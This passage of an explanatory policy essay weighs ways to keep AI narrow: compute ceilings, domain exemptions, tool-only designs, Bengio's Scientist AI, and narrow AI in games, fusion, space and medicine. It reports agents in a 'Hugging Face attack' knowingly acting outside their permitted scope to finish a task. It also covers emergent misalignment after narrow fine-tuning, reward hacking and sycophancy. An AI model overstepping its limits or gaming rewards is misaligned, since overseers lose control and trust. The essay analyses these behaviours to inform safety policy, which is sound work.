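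Aguirre proposes such a limit as a backstop to liability. *Keep the Future Human* suggests a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations on the computation used to produce any model output and a speed limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, with compulsory reporting at much lower levels. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would set a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers could continue training models built before the agreement, but only for up to 10²³ further operations.

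| Model or limit | Training operations |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| Monitoring begins in MIRI's draft | 10²² |
| Ban begins in MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk"; Aguirre's reporting level | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| California's threshold for a "frontier model" | 10²⁶ |
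| Aguirre's ceiling | 10²⁷ |

The two ceilings differ a thousandfold because they have different purposes. Aguirre's would allow a model trained with fifty times as much compute as GPT-4. He wants it to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he accepts that only a quite low limit is likely to prevent a disruptive AGI. MIRI's draft would stop anyone from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which was already behind the leading models when the draft appeared. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

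MIRI says it chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. A training run at the limit costs about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many universities and medium-sized companies as well as the largest laboratories.

Other proposals fall between these two. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that Trager and others suggest a threshold of 10²⁴, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵ and would also count a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

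Aguirre's speed limit is generous too. The original GPT-4 needed roughly 560 trillion operations to produce one token, a word or part of a word. At the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, a similar system could produce about 180,000 tokens a second. If a person thinks at about seven tokens a second, the system would be about 25,000 times as fast.

Any fixed compute limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with 10²⁴ operations after about 15 months, and with 10²² after about five and a half years, when such a training run would fall below the level at which monitoring starts. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and monitored runs could use only techniques on an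 approved list.

### Exemptions for narrow AI

The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show how many things the model can do. AlphaFold 2 is well below MIRI's monitoring level. But ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have prohibited it unless it received an exemption. A developer could train a small general chatbot with a tenth as much compute.

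The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that the body's director-general considers safe. An exempt project could use more than 10²⁴ training operations under supervision. In the monitored range, inspectors would approve projects by default. The United States and China could each veto these decisions.

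The draft doesn't define medical technology, and a developer could exploit that. For example, a company might apply to train a hospital model with 10²⁵ operations. The model would read medical records, talk to patients, search the literature, order tests and write software to analyse clinical trials. These tasks are all medical, but a model that can do them all could probably also write software for a bank. The exemption would therefore allow the largest training runs for developers who could convincingly describe a general system in medical terms. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges the wider problem that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

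Developers could also keep the official count low, for example by having an older, larger model write the text on which a smaller one trains. MIRI's draft counts operations that adjust a model's parameters. Writing the text doesn't adjust any, so the older model's operations seem not to count, although inspectors of a monitored run would see the data and could refuse permission.

The accounting rules in Keep the Future Human would close this gap by counting the compute used to produce a model's inputs, training data and predecessors. The count would go back through earlier AI systems until it reached a point where a person had made a significant change. But a developer that trains on web pages has no record of which models wrote them, or how much compute those models used, so it could only estimate the total.

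A limit on training compute also misses compute used after training. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer before they answer, which takes more compute during use but not during training. Scher and colleagues recognise this as an early sign that training compute may become a worse guide to ability. Aguirre's speed limit would cover the most extreme cases.

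### Keeping each system to one domain

Acemoglu would divide AI by the work it does. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he argues that laboratories are damaging their models by training a single general model to do well at one task after another.

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and a scoring system rewards good results. They do this for coding, legal work, advanced mathematics and much else, adjusting the same underlying model each time. Acemoglu thinks the model may "overfit", learning to score well instead of doing the task well. These changes could then affect how it behaves in other fields in ways nobody can foresee, a result he calls distorted intelligence.

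He is open about how much of this is conjecture. He treats it as established that companies train models on imperfect measures and that the models cheat, flatter users and give wrong answers too confidently. He only raises the possibility that repeated adjustment of one model is an important cause, and says the models are too complex for anyone to know for sure. His overall diagnosis, which he calls his "suspicion", is that the laboratories have built a brittle house of cards rather than a system on its way to superintelligence.

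Acemoglu's evidence from the Hugging Face attack fits his diagnosis but doesn't establish the cause. The agents' reasoning logs show that they knew the attack was outside their permitted scope. They went ahead because the task seemed impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same. Anthropic similarly attributed its own breaches to models willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Acemoglu concludes that the means of controlling these systems don't work, whereas others think the systems want to act autonomously. Both explanations predict agents that will break rules to finish a job. A model trained only for cybersecurity might also have carried out the same attack.

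A 2025 experiment gives better support for one part of his argument. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. When the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user request it for a security class, the effect disappeared. So training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task, depending on the task's apparent purpose.

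Acemoglu proposes using simpler measures that are harder to game and building applications for single domains, each with its own carefully chosen measure. He reasons that if only lawyers use a model trained for legal work, any flaws that come from optimizing for its measure shouldn't cause problems elsewhere. This could contain some kinds of harm, but it wouldn't help a client if the legal model has learned that judges' names and confident citations earn high scores, whether or not the cases exist.

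He would prefer a separate model built for each domain, but he considers it more realistic for each domain to have an application that uses only some of a general model's abilities. That arrangement leaves the general model in place, and someone has to keep improving it. Anyone who gets around the application's restrictions can still use the model's other abilities. Betley and colleagues' result is also a warning about this approach, because adapting a general model to one domain may change how it behaves outside that domain.

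A rule based on domains depends on how broadly people define them. A company could register a product for "business support" and include nearly all office work. Even an honest definition can cover dangerous work. Coding is a single domain, but a system that excels at it can help build the next AI model or break into a hospital's computers.

### How tools became agents

A rule could restrict whether a system acts, rather than what it knows or which field it works in. Researchers have argued about this since 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Karnofsky agreed that an AI agent with general intelligence would be dangerous, but he saw no need to build one. His example was Google Maps, which only suggests a route. He argued that a far more capable system could work the same way, finding the action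 that would best achieve an aim and explaining it to a person instead of carrying it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that a tool would have many of the same problems as an agent. Drivers can judge a route at a glance because they know what a good one looks like, but a plan to end a disease could have thousands of consequences, and the system would have to rank millions of possible plans before showing anyone the best. If the ranking left out something people care about, the top plan might be disastrous, and the person who approved it might not notice the flaw. Yudkowsky added that tool AI wasn't a common proposal among leading thinkers about AGI.

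A few years later the writer Gwern Branwen added an economic objection. A person who has to approve every step slows the system down and costs money, so companies that remove the person will outcompete those that don't. He also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. For instance, a system that can choose which experiment to run next will learn more from a fixed budget than one that has to take whatever data it receives. Even a company that only wanted good answers would therefore have a reason to train an agent.

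In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected highly capable AI to take the form of many services, each of which performs a task. One of those services would be developing new services, so together they could eventually cover nearly any kind of work. AI research could speed itself up in the same way, without a single agent that rewrites itself, and agents would be one type of product among many.

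Translation is Drexler's example of a safe service that could become superhuman. A translation system benefits from knowing a great deal about the world, but its task is still only to translate. Drexler also partly answered Yudkowsky's concern about plans by arguing that developers can train a system to give good advice without training it to get the advice accepted, so the training doesn't reward manipulating the client. However, he warned that competition might still favour systems with appealing messages, and that AI services could make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

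By 2026, events had gone largely as Branwen expected. The first popular chatbots mostly answered questions. Their developers then connected them to web browsers, let them run software, and began to sell them as agents that could complete long tasks unaided. The steep rise METR measured was in this kind of unaided work. A chatbot that only explained how to do the work was worth less to customers than one that did it.

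Drexler was right that people would mostly give AI systems bounded jobs. But they usually give those jobs to one general model rather than separate services, which Acemoglu objects to. Yudkowsky's concern has appeared in a mild form as sycophancy, where a model trained on users' approval tells them what they want to hear. A person can still use a chatbot as Karnofsky suggested, by asking for a plan and carrying it out alone. Competition didn't limit companies to offering AI for that kind of use, so keeping AI as a tool would require a rule.

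One possible rule would require a person to approve every action that affects the outside world. It would cover an agent that books flights or changes files on another company's computers. But a company could comply by paying somebody to click "approve" several hundred times an hour. The rule also wouldn't prevent harm that comes through people, such as when a scientist follows a tool's accurate instructions for making a virus more contagious.

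### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is trying to build a system that stays a tool because of how it is trained. He leads research at LawZero, a non-profit that began with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its "Scientist AI" would have broad knowledge and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own, including any for what people did with its answers.

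Bengio's team published its main theoretical result, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in the summer of 2026. LawZero explains the reasoning in the accompanying release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Today's chatbots first learn to imitate human writing, then to give answers that users approve of. Imitation can pass on human drives, and rewards for approval can teach a model to influence the people who give them. Either could produce unintended goals that don't show in the model's answers.

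LawZero changes the training in two ways. First, the system learns to treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody made a claim, not as a fact. If people claim on a thousand web pages that a diet cures cancer, the system has to explain why they wrote that, and the diet working is only one possible explanation. Second, LawZero rewards the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero calls this "consequence invariance".

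Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail, and a pessimistic forecast would start a panic that brings the bank down. If the system is rewarded whenever its forecasts come true, it could learn to cause panics. Under consequence invariance, training never rewards the system for having changed the outcome, so it does not push the system toward causing panics.

The team argues mathematically from these conditions that the training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. The argument holds only if an actual system meets the conditions, which include assumptions about the engineering and about what statements mean. The paper does not test a trained model, but it discusses what a concrete design would still require.

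LawZero has since adopted shorter-term goals. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said that the Hugging Face attack and earlier advances in hacking had convinced him that things could go wrong sooner than he had thought. His group now wants to show that another way of training AI can avoid reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score and tries to hide it.

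A boundary based on goals, unlike a limit on generality, would permit very broad knowledge. But compliance would be hard to check, because two models could give identical answers while only one had hidden aims, so inspectors would have to examine how the developer trained the model. People could also turn an honest predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. LawZero's design leaves actions to separate software that people can audit, with a guardrail that withholds answers whose estimated risk is too high, but someone who stole the predictor could run it without the guardrail.

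Scientist AI also conflicts with low compute limits. Bengio told The Guardian that a system monitoring an AI agent must be at least as smart as the agent, and that he hopes to persuade donors, governments or laboratories to fund training at the scale of the leading models. That scale would be far above MIRI's ceiling. A regulator might allow the training, because MIRI lists safety evaluations as a possible exemption, but a monitor that understands everything a frontier agent does would be one of the most capable general models in the world.

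### Whether narrow training stays narrow

A line between narrow and general systems is of little use if a system classed as narrow can become general. Language models became general even though their developers began by training them on what looks like one narrow task, predicting the next word. The text included legal arguments, computer programs and chess games, and a model that predicts all of these well has to learn something about each. AlphaFold could not become general this way, because more training on proteins would not teach it unrelated tasks such as writing a contract.

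Mathematics and coding are the important cases between narrow and general AI. AI has advanced fastest in these fields, probably because a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program runs, which makes it easy to reward the right answer. If those gains carry over to everything else, a company limited to mathematics and coding would still be building general AI.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that skills in mathematics and coding carry over very far to other work. He points out that people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other difficult jobs well, but that a country would not get rich by training everybody in mathematics and selling the world mathematical advice. He suspects that clever people are mostly better at absorbing what others have already worked out, rather than having a few general tricks for learning. If so, an AI that became superhuman at mathematics would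 still have to learn medicine, plumbing and management more or less separately. Hanson expects that even explosive progress in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy.

He also notes that spending on programmers' wages hasn't risen noticeably, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. This is weak evidence so far, because slow adoption could hide a large improvement in what the models can do. Companies have had about a year to respond to capable coding agents, and many haven't yet been through a full round of hiring decisions. Colleagues may also reject a good program because they have no time to check it.

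In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics carried little of that gain over to other fields. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. The model often lost some of its general ability when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but its gains carried over well to other kinds of work when it learned by reinforcement, trying problems and receiving rewards for correct answers.

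The training data were mathematical in both cases, so an inspector who looked only at the data's subject could not have predicted the difference. Reinforcement learning is also the method leading laboratories use most for mathematics and coding, which makes Hanson's position harder to defend for current models. But the experiment shows only that narrow training can improve a general model, because it began with a model that had already learned from a huge range of text. A model trained on mathematics from the start might not become general.

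Exemptions for narrow AI could therefore depend on all the data a model was trained on and what it can produce, rather than on its stated purpose. ESM3 would qualify because it was trained on proteins and produces proteins, but the imaginary hospital model would not, because it needs to understand and write ordinary language. MIRI's draft already requires developers to show inspectors the code and data for any monitored run, so regulators could apply this test with little extra access.

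A strict test for narrowness would rule out some useful systems. In 2024, researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo built an experimental driving model called EMMA on top of Google's Gemini, so that it could use Gemini's general knowledge of the world to interpret road scenes. EMMA only drives, but a strict test would count it as general because of the model underneath, and Waymo would have to give up that knowledge. A lenient test would give every developer a reason to start with a general model and call the product narrow.

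Hanson would avoid drawing the line at all. He suggests requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance of around $100 billion for each disaster. Whether a system was narrow or general, insurers would charge a small premium if they thought the project was safe and one high enough to slow or stop it if they thought it was dangerous. Someone would still have to decide which companies need the insurance, and insurance has the same weakness as liability when the disaster could be extinction.

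## Choosing where the effort should go: games, energy, space and medicine

Anyone who funds narrow AI has to choose a field, wherever the legal line is drawn. Three questions help compare the options: what narrow AI has achieved in the field, how much harm it could do there at worst, and whether the work contributes to general AI.

Someone who wants better science may care mostly about achievement, but feedback matters at least as much to someone who fears general AI, because a project that brings general AI closer defeats their purpose. Even a completely narrow system can create feedback. A training method invented for one task may work for others, revenue from a popular product may fund better chips, and a new power station may supply a data centre.

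### Games and learning from rewards

DeepMind began with games because a computer can play them millions of times and the score shows how well it did. DeepMind used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-reward method that developers now also use to improve language models. In a game, the reward is usually points, and it may come long after the move that earned it.

One way to handle the delay is to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action a when the game is in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate:

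new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state, s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less, and α sets the size of the adjustment.

For example, suppose a program estimates that moving its paddle left is worth 5 points. It moves left, scores 1 point and reaches a screen where its estimate for the best action is 6. With γ at 0.9, the move now seems to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 points. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14. Over many games, such updates also raise the estimates for the earlier moves that made the points possible.

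An Atari game has too many possible screens for a program to list a value for each. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to estimate the values from the picture alone. It learned from random samples of stored experience so that a run of nearly identical frames would not dominate its training. The network beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

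*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls this step from pixels to joystick actions a major achievement, because nobody had to describe each game to the program by hand. It adds that a few Atari games stayed difficult, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player earns nothing until they have made a long series of correct moves. Researchers did not report success across 57 games until 2020.

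### From Go to StarCraft

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so a program cannot search them all. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) explains that AlphaGo learned plausible moves from human games, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games.

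AlphaZero extended this approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules. For each position, its network produces move probabilities, p, and a predicted result, v. A search then looks ahead along the most promising lines and produces better move probabilities, π. The game ends with a result, z, of −1, 0 or +1, and training changes the network's parameters, θ, to reduce:

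(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win. The part with the logarithm shrinks as the network's immediate choice of moves gets closer to what the search found by looking ahead. The last part, weighted by a constant c, discourages extreme parameter values. The next search uses the improved network and finds still better moves, so the program can teach itself.

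AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The training was short but used a lot of computing power, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating practice games at the same time.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The chess copy couldn't play Go, so each trained system was narrow, but the method was general. A rule based only on what a finished system can do would not have accounted for the method's generality.

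StarCraft II was harder because players act in real time and see only part of the map. A program has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. If it trains only against itself, it can also cycle through strategies without improving, like someone switching from rock to paper to scissors and back. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a "League" of programs, some trained only to expose the main program's weaknesses.

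AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, with limits on how quickly it could act. It first copied human games until it could beat 84% of players, then improved by learning from rewards. DeepMind considered the copying essential in a game with so many possible strategies.

The worst harm from game-playing AI comes from using its methods in real combat, since a program that loses at StarCraft harms nobody. In 2020, a program trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a contest run by a US defence research agency. In 2023, AI flew a modified F-16 against a piloted one.

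### How games feed back into general AI

Graphics chips are the oldest example. Nvidia designed them to draw game scenes, which requires the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once. Neural networks need similar arithmetic. In 2012, researchers used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and DeepMind later used graphics chips to train AlphaGo Zero. Players had funded years of chip development that AI researchers could use for free. That contribution is mostly in the past. Demand from data centres now drives the design of AI chips, so funding another game would hardly affect it.

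Game worlds are now a more important source of feedback. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of Gemini on recordings of people playing games such as No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The agent sees only the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. When a user tells it to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it works out that the user means the red one.

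SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor in the games it had trained on and came close to human players, although it was weaker at combat and gathering resources. It could also learn a new game without human examples, using one Gemini model to set tasks and another to score its attempts. The team says it aims to build general-purpose agents and eventually robots. Game researcher Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, found the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had failed. He was less sure about robots because the real world is harder than games in some ways and easier in others.

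Commercial games are limited in number, so DeepMind also generates new worlds. Its Genie 3 model turns a written description into a scene that a user or an agent can move through. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) call such models a key stepping stone towards AGI. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that DeepMind used Genie 3 to test its SIMA agent.

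Genie 4 followed in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 4 Argon broke a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* notes that two minutes is still short for training.

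The same month, four Gemini 4 Argon agents finished Minecraft by killing its final enemy, a dragon. 24sata's *AI podvig*, a Croatian news report, says they took 27 hours and 14 minutes, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. A fifth agent watched for cheating. The run would cost an ordinary customer about $1,620. DeepMind said that to work reliably with people, agents need to be able to coordinate a team, recover from failure and pursue a goal for more than a day.

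These agents had no special training for Minecraft. Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore* describes them as general coding agents like those software engineers use, and contrasts them with DeepMind's Go and StarCraft systems. DeepMind is also using the online space game EVE Online to study memory and long-term planning, according to *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (Scarr, 2026).

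How much a game project helps frontier AI development depends on the type of project. A chess program or a better opponent for one racing game offers little to a frontier developer now that the basic methods are public, but a large open world with thousands of different tasks is valuable to anyone training an agent.

### Energy and fusion control

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma away from its walls. Plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. In a power plant, atomic nuclei in the plasma would fuse and release energy. A tall, narrow plasma holds heat better but becomes unstable more quickly, so the magnets have to correct it thousands of times a second.

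Engineers normally calculate the magnet settings in advance and design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to redo much of this work when they want a different shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network. They specified the plasma they wanted and rewarded the network according to how close it came at each moment.

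The researchers trained the network in a simulator, using a larger network, the critic, to estimate how much reward each action would lead to. The smaller network, which would run the machine, had to send commands 10,000 times a second. The researchers also varied the simulated conditions and ended a run whenever the plasma entered a region where they did not trust the simulator.

They then connected the small network to a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, without any further training, and it controlled all 19 magnetic coils. The team wanted to keep the plasma current within 5,000 amperes of the target and the shape within 2 cm, and the typical errors were 620 amperes and 0.75 cm. The network also held two separate plasmas in the machine for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think older methods could probably do this too, but only with much more engineering, so the main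 achievement was faster design. The experiments lasted about a second and were not meant to produce net energy.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The partners use TORAX, DeepMind's free plasma simulator, to look for better ways to run SPARC. At the time, CFS planned to turn SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025).

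In January 2026, CFS began building a digital copy of SPARC with Nvidia and Siemens. CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Siemens, NVIDIA Will Develop Fusion Digital Twin* that this would turn years of experiments into weeks of simulation. SPARC had not yet started running when he made this forecast. By October, Antipov (2026) was reporting in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* on plans for the copy to learn from each of SPARC's pulses.

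Federico Felici and Jonas Buchli, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, have founded Fusionality to sell ready-made control systems. Felici says 80% of every company's control system is the same. In 24tv.ua's *Бывшие инженеры Google собираются обуздать самую горячую плазму во Вселенной*, he adds that he would not want AI to run a whole reactor and sees it as a way to improve particular components.

A failed controller can damage a tokamak, but it can't cause a runaway reaction, because fusion stops when the plasma cools. The worst plausible harm from AI in energy is probably a regional blackout, where a faulty or hacked grid controller could cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

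The plasma controller contributes little to wider AI development, because a small network trained on magnet readings can't become a chatbot. Electricity from fusion could contribute more, since AI developers need huge amounts of power and a shortage can delay a data centre even when the chips are ready. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in CFS since 2021 and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from its first commercial plant, according to Commercial Fusion's *deepmind and cfs announce research partnership*. NEI Magazine gives the plant's planned output as 400 megawatts, so the agreement covers half of it. If an AI chip and its cooling together use 1.5 kilowatts, 200 megawatts would run about 130,000 chips.

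Saving energy can have the same effect. In 2016, DeepMind reported that AI had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%, which left more power for computing.

The fusion plant will not join the grid until the early 2030s, so it cannot power data centres before then. Developers will meanwhile use gas, nuclear and solar power. New supply also helps homes, factories and the climate. Fusion is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who worries about general AI in the next five years, though someone who wants electricity to limit AI for decades has more reason to object.

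### Space and data centres in orbit

Spacecraft need some independence because radio signals take up to about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma et al., 2023) reports that Perseverance's navigation software assessed the ground for 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year. The earlier rover Opportunity drove 2.4 km this way in 14 years.

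The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, carried a small neural network that discarded cloudy pictures so the satellite did not waste time transmitting them. Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used AI to find ships in satellite images. They estimated that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems.

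General models have started to do some of this work. In December 2025, NASA engineers had Anthropic's Claude plan two drives for Perseverance, covering about 450 metres in total. They checked the commands in a simulation before sending them.

Military targeting is one of the most serious harms, because a system that finds fishing boats can also find warships. Another is a collision between satellites, because the debris could destroy other satellites and make some orbits unusable for decades.

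Rover navigation and ship detection contribute little to general AI, but the space industry is now directly involved in AI computing. In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI, his AI company, which develops the Grok chatbot. A few days earlier, SpaceX had asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Musk wrote that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity every year.

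Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, and a data centre there doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 for its own research project, Suncatcher. Its researchers estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram before launch costs were comparable to the energy costs of a data centre on the ground.

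Cooling is also difficult because space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. At 27°C, an ideal flat panel radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side. A 100-megawatt data centre would need at least 109,000 square metres of these panels, about 15 football pitches. Hotter panels could be smaller, but real panels also absorb some sunlight.

Orbital data centres may never compete with those on the ground, but if they do, cheaper rockets will make AI computing cheaper. A grant for studying satellite images would have little effect on that, whereas money for heavy launch capacity could directly support a frontier developer.

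### Medicine and biology

A protein's shape largely determines what it does. To predict the shape from the chain of amino acids, AlphaFold 2 starts by collecting similar proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together through evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit with the other.

The network keeps one set of information about the related sequences and another about each pair of amino acids, and it repeatedly uses each to improve the other. It also learns that if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Another part of the network turns this information into a three-dimensional structure, which the system refines by feeding it back through the network several times. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its answer is.

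*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a blind test of AlphaFold on protein structures that had not yet been published. AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method.

Researchers who use AlphaFold still need experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) found in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that even AlphaFold's most confident predictions had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures. About a tenth of these predictions had substantial errors.

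Experiments have continued alongside AlphaFold. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This suggests that predictions help people choose and interpret experiments. But scientists who adopt a new tool early may already be more productive, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole increase.

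Breast screening provides more direct evidence about patients. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had their scans read either by radiologists in the usual way or with help from a narrow AI system. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists did 44% fewer scan readings. In results published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the AI-supported method was no worse. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

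Biology could also do the worst harm of the four fields, because knowledge that helps prevent or treat a disease can sometimes help people cause one.

Protein and scan-reading models provide little technical feedback to general AI development. They learn from specialised data, and more ideas passed from language models to AlphaFold than the other way. However, Hassabis expects future general systems to use AlphaFold as a tool when they need a protein's structure, so a narrow model can still make a general one more useful. Under a proposal to aim frontier computing power at cancer, there would be much more feedback if researchers trained a general model than if they trained models only on tumours and proteins.

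### Whether specialised models still win

If general models do everything better, narrow AI becomes a poor substitute, and redirection costs more. The answer currently depends on the field.

Specialised models still lead in protein structure. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, announced a system that, by its own account, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Hassabis's plan for general models to call on AlphaFold also suggests that he does not expect them to replace it soon.

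Weather forecasting is similar. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a specialised AI model alongside its traditional one since 2025, and reported that the AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures. Nvidia released another family of specialised weather models in January 2026. These models learn from decades of global temperature, wind and pressure measurements. Chatbots can explain the forecasts but have not replaced the models.

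General models have taken over from specialized systems in mathematics. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini called Deep Think reached gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Hassabis reported that by March 2026 DeepMind was applying Deep Think to more open-ended problems in science and engineering.

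The type of data probably explains much of this difference. People write mathematics in words and symbols, which general models already learn from, and a computer can check many of the answers. Protein structures and weather records consist largely of measurements that rarely appear in ordinary text. Specialised models are therefore likely to keep their lead longest where the important data are physical measurements.

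Hassabis also argues that specialised models are impressive, but that unlimited clean energy or cures for poorly understood diseases will require a general system that can connect different subjects and suggest new hypotheses. He may be right, but people already make such connections and use specialised tools to test their ideas. The advantage of general AI would be making these connections faster or finding ones that people miss. DeepMind's strongest evidence so far is a validation study at Imperial College London, where its AI co-scientist arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had spent years developing. The study shows that the system can reach a good hypothesis, but the researchers had already reached this one without it.

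### Comparing the four destinations

The scores below are rough judgements based on the evidence above. A high score is good for achievement and bad for harm and feedback.

| Destination | Achievement | Worst harm | Feedback into general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
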